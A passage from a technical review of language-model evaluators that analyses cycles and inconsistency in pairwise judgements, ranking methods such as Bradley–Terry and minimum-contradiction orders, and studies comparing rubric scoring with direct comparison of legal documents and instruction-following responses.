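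On MT-Bench, reasoning raised intransitivity for both pairwise methods and both models, but it also improved accuracy. With averaged probabilities, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 76.5% to 80.0%. On RewardBench, reasoning helped Llama-3.1-8B but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.5% to 88.6%. The MT-Bench accuracy figures cover only pairs on which all the human judges agreed, and these tend to be easier. Reasoning could therefore help on clear cases while adding contradictions among close ones.

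Xu and colleagues found a larger effect with GPT-4-Turbo. For the three close models, reasoning raised the number of non-transitive instructions from 68 to 153 with the tie band, and from 23 to 47 without it. Also letting the evaluator declare ties raised the 47 to 92. A checklist of yes-or-no questions, without reasoning, only changed the 68 to 64.

A likely explanation is that reasoning makes a model too certain. Wang and colleagues found that a model's probabilities move towards 0 or 1 after it writes out an argument. If swapping the order of the responses reverses the model's conclusion, the two confident answers cancel out when averaged, leaving very little information about which response is better.

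This may also resolve an apparent conflict over position bias. Xu and colleagues report that reasoning reduced it, and the number of instructions on which all three preferences stayed the same after swapping the order rose from 217 to 301. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning made severe cases more common. On MT-Bench, the average gap between GPT-4o's judgements in the two orders fell from 0.132 to 0.108 with reasoning, but the average squared gap, which gives more weight to large differences, rose from 0.056 to 0.100. Position seems to have affected judgements less often, but to have reversed them more completely when it did.

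All these evaluators are old, so their contradiction rates can't be assumed to hold for the leading models of 2026. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and even Pokharel and colleagues' 2026 study tested only small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Stronger evaluators have so far been more consistent on the same responses, but they now often compare responses that are closer in quality, which raises the rate again.

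### Cycles without errors, and errors without cycles

If the experts' order is a single ranking, every cycle contains at least one error, because no ranking agrees with all three choices. Each pair belongs to n − 2 triples, so if a share r of all triples is cyclic, the evaluator must disagree with any given ranking on at least r/3 of the pairs. This bound is weak. In the example with p = 0.8, the cycle rate of 16% implies an error rate of at least 5.3%, but the actual error rate is 20%.

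A cycle may be correct when the reference is a set of majority choices. An evaluator that reproduced the three lawyers' cycle would match the majority on every pair, while one that produced a ranking would get at least one pair wrong. Wang and colleagues consider transitivity generally desirable in an evaluator, but acknowledge that a fully general model of preferences has to allow for cycles because people's preferences sometimes form them.

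A cycle can still cause trouble for anyone who has to act on it. Suppose the developer chooses among B, C and E from the tournament above by a knockout, in which two responses meet and the winner faces the third. Whichever response sits out the first round wins, so the developer could send the tenant the false answer because of the schedule. Adding A solves the problem, because A beats all the others. Cycles below first place don't affect the choice of the best response, but they matter when the full ranking is used. Pokharel and colleagues study the ranking of households for housing support and of patients in an emergency department, where someone's place in the queue may depend on how the system resolves a contradiction.

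The absence of cycles is even weaker evidence of quality. An evaluator that exactly reverses the experts' order has a zeta of 1 and a tau of −1. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a method could shuffle the responses at random and answer every comparison according to the shuffled order. Each run would be free of cycles, but two runs would agree only by chance. A method that gave the same contradictory answers every time would be perfectly repeatable but have a low zeta.

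Among the small models in their experiments, Llama-3-8B had the highest average zeta on all four datasets, three of housing assessments and one of emergency patients. Qwen2.5-7B gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next on all four, but it had the lowest average zeta on three of them. Neither measure uses an expert's ranking, so the results don't show which model ranked people better.

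Yu and colleagues report a non-transitivity of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, far above the other rates, but this is the share of responses that belong to a cycle of any length, with ties counted as preferences in both directions. By that measure, the tenant's tournament would score 80%, because four of its five responses (B, C, D and E) form a loop, although only 20% of its triples are cyclic. Yu and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether greater consistency brings an evaluator closer to human judgement. When they trained an evaluator on data without the contradictory choices, the share of responses in cycles fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, while agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

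## What happens as responses are added, and how is one ranking recovered?

Comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, which is 10 for five responses and 435 for thirty. Judging each pair in both orders doubles this to 20 and 870. Each new response must be compared with all the existing ones, so the thirty-first adds 30 pairs. Ranking whole models takes far more judgements, because each pair of models must be compared on every prompt. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models on 805 instructions, in both orders and with two calls per order, which comes to 611,800 calls.

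A perfect evaluator wouldn't need to compare all these pairs. A sorting algorithm can order five responses with at most seven comparisons, and for thirty the theoretical minimum is 108. It skips the other pairs by assuming transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without comparing them. It therefore can't detect a cycle, and one wrong judgement can put a response many places from its correct position. Comparing every pair takes more judgements, but the extra ones reveal contradictions and can help to correct them.

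### Why close responses make the task harder

Extra responses usually come from the same model, so most of them fall between the existing ones in quality. If five responses are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, neighbours are 2.5 points apart. With 101 responses, they are 0.1 points apart, and the evaluator's choice between neighbours is little better than chance, or depends on which one is presented first.

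The average pair needn't get harder to order, though. If response qualities are drawn uniformly at random from the same scale, 19% of pairs lie within one point of each other, however many responses there are. Five responses would have about two such pairs, and thirty would have about 83. An evaluator that struggles with close pairs therefore has almost no chance of ordering all thirty correctly, although its tau may be no lower than it was for five.

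### How zeta changes with the number of responses

Zeta, the coefficient of consistency, can fall as responses are added even if the evaluator is no less consistent. Let r be the share of triples that are circular. For an odd number of responses,

zeta = 1 − r × 4(n − 2)/(n + 1)

and for an even number the multiplier is 4(n − 1)/(n + 2). The multiplier is 2 for five responses and 3.6 for thirty, and it approaches 4 as n grows. If r stays constant, zeta therefore approaches 1 − 4r. An evaluator that makes 16% of triples circular has an expected zeta of 0.68 with five responses, 0.42 with thirty and 0.36 in the limit. To compare evaluators tested on sets of different sizes, it is better to use r.

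If the evaluator gets each pair right with the same probability p, independently of the others, then r = p(1 − p) and the limit is

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The tau between the evaluator's choices and the true order is 2p − 1, so zeta in a large set is roughly the square of that tau. At 80% accuracy, tau is 0.6 and zeta approaches 0.36. The "true order" is again whatever order the choices approximate, which may not be the experts' order.

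Most evaluators are more accurate on some pairs than on others. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by giving each response a strength, π. As Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, set it out, the probability that response i beats response j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A response of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. For three responses X, Y and Z, multiplying the probabilities around each of the two possible cycles and adding the results gives

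P(cycle) = 2πXπYπZ / ((πX + πY)(πY + πZ)(πX + πZ))

This is 25% for three equally strong responses, 18% for strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and under 2% for strengths of 100, 10 and 1.

Pokharel and colleagues study a version in which each response is stronger than the next by the same factor, e^β. With β = 0.3, the better of two neighbours wins 57% of the time, and the better of two responses ten places apart wins 95%. Cycles therefore form almost entirely among responses that are close together. The number of these close triples grows in proportion to n, while the total number of triples grows in proportion to n³, so r shrinks roughly as 1/n² and zeta approaches 1.

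This result assumes that each new response extends the range of quality. If the new responses instead fill in a fixed range, zeta falls. The table compares the two cases, starting from the same thirty responses with β = 0.3.

| Responses | Zeta, same gap between neighbours | Zeta, same total range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.999 | 0.82 |

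With the same gap, the best of 100 responses would be almost eight trillion times as strong as the worst. Repeated samples from one model probably behave more like the last column.

### Ranking households and patients

Pokharel and colleagues tested how zeta and the agreement between runs change with n. They had three small open models, Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, rank people rather than responses. The records came from assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people seeking housing support in St. Louis, and from 500 visits to an emergency department in Boston. For each pair, the model decided which household was more vulnerable or which patient staff should see first.

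For each dataset, the researchers first chose 30 people across the priority levels and had the models compare all 435 pairs. They then ran sparse tournaments on the full datasets, comparing a random 40% of the pairs, or about 97,000 comparisons per run for the families. A sparse tournament still gives an unbiased estimate of r, because the researchers can count cycles among the triples in which all three pairs were compared. Comparing 40% of the pairs covers 6.4% of the triples, or about 1.3 million for 500 people.

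To measure agreement between runs, they repeated each sparse tournament with a new random selection of pairs and computed tau between the two rankings. They produced the rankings with Rank Centrality, which scores each item by how much time a hypothetical walker spends there if it keeps moving towards items that beat the current one.

The table gives zeta, averaged over two runs, followed by tau between those runs.

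| People ranked | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.867 / 0.880 | 0.815 / 0.885 | 0.793 / 0.930 |
| Young people | 0.917 / 0.923 | 0.851 / 0.887 | 0.839 / 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 / 0.895 | 0.839 / 0.896 | 0.819 / 0.897 |

Among single adults, who are not in the table, DeepSeek's model came last on both measures. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that testers who use only one measure may choose the wrong model. The results for families support this, since Qwen2.5-7B was clearly the most repeatable and the least consistent. The evidence from the other groups is weaker. Among emergency patients, the three taus differ by only 0.002, and among young people, Qwen2.5-7B leads Llama-3-8B by 0.001. Differences this small don't establish a ranking when each model has only one pair of runs.

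#### What stayed constant and what rose

As the number of people grew, r stayed about the same and agreement between runs rose. Agreement rose because each person is in more comparisons when the group is larger, so a few unlucky pairings matter less. If 40% of the pairs are compared, each person is in about 12 comparisons in a group of 30 and about 279 in a group of 698.

Simulations with the evenly spaced model showed the same effect. When Pokharel and colleagues adjusted the noise to keep zeta at 0.5 for every size, tau between two complete runs was about 0.55 for 20 items and 0.79 for 100. In another simulation, with 30 items, agreement rose from 0.55 when each run used 20% of the pairs to 1.0 when each used all of them, while the estimate of zeta stayed near 0.86. Agreement had to reach 1.0 because both runs drew on the same simulated tournament, so their data were identical once they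 used every pair.

A constant r is expected whatever the evaluator does, because the researchers varied n by taking random subsets of the people they had already compared. Every triple is equally likely to end up in such a subset, so the expected share of cycles is the same at every size. The result therefore doesn't support their interpretation that the models' errors don't depend on how far apart two people are. A Bradley–Terry evaluator's errors do depend on that distance, and it would also have shown a constant r in this test.

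The level of zeta doesn't settle the matter either. Pokharel and colleagues expected it to be very close to 1 for hundreds of people, which is right if the gap between neighbours stays the same as people are added. If people differ over a fixed range, the model can give a zeta of about 0.82 for 500 people, well within the range of the three language models' scores. It would be better to test whether the language models reverse distant pairs less often than close ones.

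The experiment supports a way to test consistency with fewer comparisons. A complete tournament of 30 items is enough for a rough estimate of r, and the formula for zeta then predicts zeta for a larger set drawn from the same population. The formula doesn't predict how repeatable the larger ranking will be, since that also depends on the number of comparisons per item.

### Three ways to combine the choices

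In the tournament used earlier to count cycles, A beats every other response, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. Only the choice of E over B disagrees with the lawyer's order.

The simplest method is to rank by wins, which puts A first, ties B with C at two wins each, and ties D with E at one each. This ranking reverses none of the lawyer's pairs, but the two ties lower its plain tau to 0.80. Breaking the ties by direct comparison puts B above C and D above E, which restores the lawyer's order. This tie-break wouldn't work if three responses tied on wins and formed a cycle among themselves.

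Another method is to fit a Bradley–Terry model by choosing the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Butler and Whelan note that, at the best fit, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In a complete tournament, a stronger response always has more expected wins, so ranking by strength gives the same order as ranking by win count, with the same ties.

The model can't give A a finite strength because A won all its comparisons, and raising its strength always makes those results more likely. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives the same explanation for any undefeated item. Ford proved in 1957 that finite strengths exist only if no group of responses won every comparison with the rest, and A is such a group by itself.

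This is common in small sets. If an evaluator is right on 80% of pairs, some response among five wins all its comparisons 55% of the time. Butler and Whelan set aside the comparisons whose outcome is certain under the model and fit the rest. Here that means placing A first and fitting the model to the other four responses, which gives B and C a strength of 3 and D and E a strength of 1. On this estimate, E had only a 25% chance of beating B.

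The third method finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. The lawyer's order, A, B, C, D, E, contradicts only the choice of E over B. Every ranking must contradict at least one choice because the choices contain two cycles, B–C–E and B–D–E. The cycles share only the choice of E over B, so reversing any other single choice would leave at least one cycle intact. The lawyer's order is therefore the only ranking with a single contradiction.

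Win counts don't reflect which opponents a response beat. This matters most in sparse tournaments, where one response may have met mostly weak opponents and another mostly strong ones. A Bradley–Terry model adjusts for this difference. A complete tournament needs no such adjustment because every response meets all the others.

In simulations with 50 items, Pokharel and colleagues found that Rank Centrality, Bradley–Terry and win counts were almost equally accurate. Bradley–Terry and win counts had to give the same order because the tournaments were complete, so only the comparison with Rank Centrality is informative.

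### Why the fewest contradictions are hard to find

A program can check all 120 orders of five responses, but thirty responses have about 2.7 × 10³² orders, so it needs a shortcut. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) describes the same task for sport, where the aim is to minimise upsets, meaning wins by the lower-ranked player. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem. Each result is drawn as an arrow between two players, and the task is to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles.

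Overlapping cycles make this difficult. In the tenant's tournament, both cycles contain the same choice, so overruling it removes both. In a larger tournament, each choice may belong to many cycles, and the best one to overrule depends on which others have already been overruled. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of n, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

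*k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) calls a ranking with the fewest contradictions a Slater ranking. Finding one is no easier in tournaments, where every pair has a winner, than in the general case. According to the paper, Alon, Conitzer, and Charbit and colleagues independently proved this, which had long been an open question. A related method, Kemeny's rule, also accounts for the margin by which each response won, which is useful when several evaluators judge every pair. Finding a Kemeny ranking can be hard with as few as four evaluators.

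One way to check a proposed ranking is to look for cycles that have no choice in common. Every ranking must contradict at least one choice in each cycle, so three such cycles mean at least three contradictions. For tournaments of five, the largest number of such cycles always equals the smallest possible number of contradictions. In larger tournaments, the smallest number of contradictions can be higher. Song and colleagues give an exact method for a special class of tournaments in which the two numbers always match, but its running time can grow with the ninth power of n.

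These limits rarely matter when ranking responses to one prompt. For up to about 20 responses, a program can find the best order exactly by solving the problem for every subset, since 20 responses have only about a million subsets. For larger sets, Song and colleagues cite a method by Mathieu and Schudy that comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum in polynomial time, although the time increases steeply as the percentage shrinks.

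### Which errors a ranking can correct

The evaluator wrongly preferred E to B, but the ranking with the fewest contradictions corrected this because C and D lie between them. The evaluator also preferred B to C and C to E, and B to D and D to E, so placing E above B would contradict at least two of its choices instead of one. If only one response lay between B and E, the three choices would form a cycle, and three different rankings would tie with one contradiction each. Swapping two neighbouring responses creates no cycle, so the error would go undetected.

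Adding responses therefore gives more indirect evidence about distant pairs. Suppose again that an evaluator gets each pair right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The table shows approximately how well a ranking by win counts matches the true order.

| Responses | Zeta | Tau of the individual choices | Tau of the win-count ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
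| 100 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Combining the choices barely improves the ranking when there are five responses. With more responses, each win count includes more choices, and the errors increasingly cancel out. The ranking improves even though zeta falls and individual choices are no more accurate.

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, prove a stronger result for the ranking with the fewest contradictions. They assume that the evaluator judges each pair only once, that its errors are independent, and that its probability of being right exceeds one half by a fixed margin. When the number of responses, n, is large, this ranking very probably places every response within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position. The total displacement grows only in proportion to n, so the average displacement stays roughly constant. The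 share of discordant pairs therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows, although the exact order remains impossible to recover.

The algorithm needs only about n log n comparisons, but the bound on its running time is useful mainly in theory because its exponent grows as the inverse fourth power of the margin (accuracy minus 0.5). At 80% accuracy the margin is 0.3, and 1/0.3⁴ is about 123.

Even when zeta is low, more data can still produce a good ranking if the errors are independent, though it won't remove the contradictions. The results above count against Pokharel and colleagues' advice to treat a low zeta as a fault in the comparisons that no amount of additional data will fix. In their own simulations, rankings with a zeta of 0.5 were much more stable for 100 items than for 20.

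The assumption that mistakes are independent is the weak point, because a language model tends to repeat the same kind of mistake. Suppose E, the response that gets the law wrong, is also the longest, and the evaluator prefers it to every other response for that reason. The choices then form the ranking E, A, B, C, D, which has no cycles and a zeta of 1, but a tau of only 0.2 with the lawyer's order. Win counts, Bradley–Terry and the search for the fewest contradictions would all put E first. Comparing more responses wouldn't help either, because E would beat any that were shorter.

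### Tournaments between models

Xu and colleagues tested whether a full tournament ranks models better than comparing each one with a fixed opponent, as the AlpacaEval benchmark does. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair among 20 models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The table gives the Kendall correlation (tau, as a percentage) with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. Length control adjusts statistically for the evaluator's preference for longer responses.

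| Method | Without length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 63.2% | 82.1% |
| Every pair, with Bradley–Terry | 68.4% | 86.3% |

With length control, the tournament raised the correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the number of discordant pairs fell from 17 to 13. Without length control, it fell from 35 to 30. These improvements are modest for ten times as many comparisons between models. Length control removed 18 discordant pairs from the fixed-opponent ranking and 17 from the tournament ranking, so correcting one shared bias helped about four times as much as adding opponents.

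The correlation also depended slightly on how preferences were entered into the Bradley–Terry model. Using the evaluator's probabilities directly, so that a preference of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a win, gave the 68.4%. Rounding every preference to a win or a loss lowered the correlation to 66.3%, because two more pairs were discordant. This is only weak evidence for using probabilities, since it comes from a single set of 20 models.

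To reduce the number of comparisons, Xu and colleagues propose a scheme based on Swiss-system tournaments, in which players face opponents of similar strength. The scheme first compares a new model with a randomly chosen model that already has a rating. It then updates the estimated strengths, compares the new model with the closest one in strength that it hasn't yet been compared with, and repeats these steps until it has made about log₂(M) comparisons, where M is the number of models. Adding a twentieth model takes five comparisons instead of 19, and building the whole ranking takes 65 instead of 190. The resulting rankings matched Chatbot Arena's almost as well as rankings from full tournaments, which compare every pair of models.

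The savings may not apply to ranking responses to one prompt. Each comparison between models averages judgements on 805 instructions, which makes it fairly reliable, whereas a comparison between two responses is a single judgement. If an evaluator is right 80% of the time, five such judgements in a row will all be correct only 33% of the time, and an early mistake can lead the search to the wrong part of the ranking.

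### Training without contradictory choices

Training can also make the evaluator itself more consistent. *ELSPR*, by Yu and colleagues, removes contradictory judgements from an evaluator's training data. To train Qwen2.5-7B as an evaluator, they had the larger Qwen2.5-Max compare 14 models' responses to each question in pairs, showing it each pair in both orders. Within each group of responses linked by cycles, the method ranks the responses by their wins and discards every judgement that doesn't match this ranking. This removed about 20% of the data, and they trained the smaller model on the rest.

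On questions from the same source as each evaluator's training data, filtering that data reduced the average share of responses caught in cycles from 59.9% to 46.7%. Removing a random 20% of the data instead gave 60.1%, so using less data doesn't explain the drop. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved by a similar amount after filtering.

The small rise in agreement with people, to 67.1%, may be due to chance, because the test had only about 650 questions. The filtered evaluator was more consistent than Qwen2.5-Max, which supplied its training judgements, but agreed with people slightly less often (67.1% against 68.9%).

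The filter discards judgements that don't match the win counts, even when they are correct. In the tenant's tournament, it would discard the mistaken choice of E over B, but also two correct choices, B over C and D over E, because the responses in each of those two pairs have equal win counts. If the teacher consistently chose the longer response, its choices would form no cycles, and the filter would keep them all.

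## Does scoring by rubric recover the expert order better than direct comparison?

The two most direct tests had opposite results. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that lawyers came much closer to the intended order by comparing documents in pairs than by scoring them with a rubric. On *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues found that language models ranked responses better by scoring them against a checklist than by comparing them without one. In both tests, the evaluators received criteria that had already been written.

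### What each method can get wrong

If an evaluator uses a rubric to score each response once, the results can't form a cycle because each response has a single number. This is true even if the evaluator assigns points at random. Cycles can occur if the evaluator rescores both responses for every comparison. For example, it could give A 7 and B 6, then B 7 and C 6, then C 7 and A 6.

Besides lacking a criterion for misinformation, the tenant's rubric could have the wrong weights. If plain language earned 6 points instead of 1, A would get 14, B 11, D and E 6 each, and C 5, so C, a correct response, would come last because of its boilerplate. Ties are also common, even with many criteria. If two responses each have a 70% chance of meeting each of ten equally weighted criteria, they tie 19% of the time.

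Adding more evaluators doesn't correct wrong weights or missing criteria, because they all use the same flawed rubric. Rubrics that describe several score levels for each criterion can also bring back position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of rubric-based model judges, reports that some models favour the first level listed and others the last.

In a direct comparison, an evaluator can prefer A to B for a reason that no criterion mentions, or because of a difference too small to change a score. But the result has no fixed scale. In a Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to the logarithm of every strength leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so strengths aren't comparable between prompts. If the developer had only D and E, a comparison would still produce a winner, and the tenant would get a bad answer.

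### Lawyers and legal documents

Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of legal work owned by the company Harvey. The tasks include revising an indemnification clause and drafting questions for a client interview. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level they requested on six qualities, such as analytical depth, precision and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions per task and level, so lawyers rarely saw the same document.

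The 51 lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. On each task, a lawyer either scored one document from each level with Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared all three pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences.

| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Spearman's rho with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
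| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling | 82 of 90 | 51 of 90 |
| Individual judgements that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The first two rows are for a panel and the third is for single judgements, with rubric ties counted as half right. The difference between 66.9% and 54.2% has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points. On tau's scale, 66.9% and 54.2% are about 0.34 and 0.08, so one lawyer's comparisons were far less accurate than you would expect from 0.908.

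Pooling accounts for the difference. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 93% of the time, close to the observed 82 of 90 (91%). Pooling helped the rubric scores much less. They got 51 of 90 right, only slightly more than the 45 expected by chance.

The time saving depends on the number of documents. Three documents need three scores or three comparisons, but six need six scores or 15 comparisons. At the median times, both methods take a little over 28 minutes for six documents. With more documents, comparing every pair takes longer than scoring each one.

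#### Why the rubrics separated the levels so poorly

Most criteria didn't distinguish the documents. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that documents from different levels earned on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Even when an excellent document was compared with an intermediate one, it earned more points in only 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

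Missing criteria may be part of the reason. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the 84 items concerned one of the six qualities that the prompts varied, but most of those items were about completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether a document covers the right points can miss differences in judgement or nuance. The lawyers also applied the rubrics somewhat differently, with a reliability of 0.442 when scoring the same document. Penalties had little effect, since removing them raised the number of correctly ordered pairs only from 51 to 54.

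#### Language models as evaluators

Direct comparison also beat rubric scoring for all eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested. The table shows, for the lawyers and five of the models, the share of individual judgements that matched the intended order.

| Evaluator | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
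| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Four of the five models did worse than chance with the rubric. For GPT-5.4, the main cause was penalties. It gave intermediate, good and excellent documents averages of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, but then deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, which left the excellent documents with the lowest total. Without the deductions, it would have ordered 64 of the 90 pairs of levels correctly instead of 33. The excellent documents were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, so they contained more to penalise. If the deductions were justified, some of the excellent documents weren't better than those at lower levels.

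The researchers also compared the models' pooled orders with the lawyers'. For GPT-5.4, the mean rho was 0.375 when the model and the lawyers both used direct comparison and 0.200 when both used the rubric. For GPT-5.4-mini, the means were 0.611 and 0.242. These figures are all much lower than 0.908, but they are closer to a test against expert orderings because they don't depend on the intended order.

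### An order that no expert judged

The main weakness of *JudgmentBench* is that its reference order comes from the prompts. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and found the variation realistic, but no expert ranked the documents to create the reference. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one 69 times in 100 and the good one to the intermediate one 67 times. Yang and colleagues had avoided setups with agreement of up to 90%, because comparison might have been too easy.

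Length is a serious complication because the higher-quality document was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. An evaluator that always chose the longer document would have beaten every lawyer and model. To test the effect of length, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons between an excellent document and a weaker one, after Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten the weaker document to make it longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

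The researchers split this effect with a simple model. Let Q be the advantage from quality and L the advantage from length:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. With documents of equal length, the lawyers would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time, not much more than the 54.2% for rubric scores. This comparison is rough because the follow-up used a subset of the pairs and had no rubric scores for the rewritten documents. The 95% interval for Q is also wide, from 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points.

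The model assumes that rewriting changed nothing but length. A longer document may contain more useful analysis, so some of the apparent length effect may be due to quality. Rewriting to reach a word count may also have made the document worse in other ways, which would hide part of the effect.

The results by seniority raise further doubt about the reference order. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience matched the intended order in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.6% for those with three years or fewer. Perhaps the senior lawyers were less impressed by length, or valued something that the prompts didn't vary. But there were only seven lawyers in the senior group and three in the junior group, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

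*EuroExec* also gives reason to doubt that rubrics lose nearly all the information about quality. Its business experts agreed with each other about equally whether they ranked the responses directly or scored them with a rubric, which would be unlikely if the rubric lost that much information. However, agreement doesn't establish accuracy, and ranking six responses at once is different from comparing them in pairs.

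### The opposite result with a checklist

Wen and colleagues compared nine general models' checklist scores with rankings based on pairwise choices the same models made without seeing the checklist.

| Evaluator | Tau-b, checklist | Tau-b, comparison without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
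| QwQ-32B | 0.356 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.308 | 0.148 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.181 | 0.048 |

All nine models did better with the checklist, by 0.13 on average. Wen and colleagues suggest that it helps because models have difficulty finding the constraints in complex instructions. The results for different kinds of instruction support this. On single-turn instructions, where all the constraints are in one message, Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better with direct comparison (0.589 against 0.561), and so did DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.397 against 0.359). When the constraints came from a system prompt, which sets standing rules for a conversation, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.415 with the checklist and 0.208 without it.

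The checklist also had an advantage built into the test, because it contains exactly the criteria that determine the reference order. An evaluator that marked every constraint correctly would never reverse a pair. The rubrics in *JudgmentBench* had no such link to the reference order.

### Which explanations have been tested

The results could differ because lawyers judged the documents in *JudgmentBench* and models judged the responses in *IF-RewardBench*. However, models also did better with comparison in *JudgmentBench*, which rules this out as the main explanation. *IF-RewardBench* provides no further evidence on this point because its human participants used only the checklist.

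Yang and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that rubrics work for large differences and fail only for small ones. After pooling, the rubric scores put excellent above intermediate, the two extremes, in 56.7% of tasks, the same share as for neighbouring levels. Direct comparison improved from 88.3% for neighbouring levels to 96.7% for the extremes. This isn't a full test, because even the widest gap may have been too narrow for the rubrics.

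The most natural explanation is that the tasks involve different kinds of quality. A checklist can state a word limit completely, but it is harder to list everything that makes legal advice persuasive. A direct test would have the same evaluators use both methods on both kinds of task, which neither study does. In the closest experiment, Yang and colleagues generated documents that were strong on some of the six qualities and weak on others, and GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs. It matched the intended order in 58% of cases with direct comparison and 45% with the rubric, so the advantage of comparison didn't depend on all six qualities rising together.

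Another explanation is that the checklist gave the evaluator useful information, which would have helped whether it scored responses or compared them. *IF-RewardBench* can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of scoring, because the models that compared responses had no checklist. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey of automated legal grading, reports that on US law exams a model that compared answers with each other while seeing the rubric did as well as one that used the rubric to score them. If this holds more widely, access to the criteria matters more than the choice between scoring and comparing. According to the survey, nobody has yet tested comparisons that use reference answers and require a reason for each criterion.

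Length probably contributed too. Favouring longer responses would have helped a lot in *JudgmentBench* but not in *IF-RewardBench*, where Wen and colleagues found that length did not confound the preferences.

#### Better rubrics and better ways to apply them

A poor result for one set of rubrics doesn't show that rubrics fail in general. For *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen and colleagues had three models of different sizes answer every question and flagged rubrics that scored a smaller model above a larger one or failed to separate them. They repaired those rubrics or removed the questions. When legal experts and a language model applied the final rubrics to the same responses, they agreed on 79.4% of the criteria. But the check depends on larger models giving better answers, and the researchers didn't test direct comparison.

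Filtering can also make evaluators agree more about how whole systems rank. In *Prosa* (2026), a test of 16 models on Brazilian Portuguese chats, three evaluator models ranked the systems identically when they used filtered rubrics. When they gave overall scores instead, the two evaluators that differed most agreed on only 7 of the 16 places. These figures don't show whether experts would produce the same ranking.

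Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, had five language models score responses from four benchmarks that experts had already graded. Giving the model the whole rubric at once produced smaller scoring errors than splitting it into separate criteria, but a method with smaller errors doesn't always produce a better order.

### Comparative judgement in education

Education researchers have argued for much longer about whether to use pairwise comparison, which they usually call comparative judgement, or a marking scheme. Comparative judgement goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at assigning a value to one. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, recommend it particularly for performance assessments,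 where a marking scheme may not describe achievement well.

In adaptive versions of direct comparison, software uses the results so far to choose each new pair, usually matching pieces of work that seem close in quality. These comparisons are the most informative because their outcomes are the hardest to predict. Supporters reported very high reliability, often higher than that of conventional marking.

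The usual measure is scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

reliability = (variance of the estimated scores − error variance) / variance of the estimated scores

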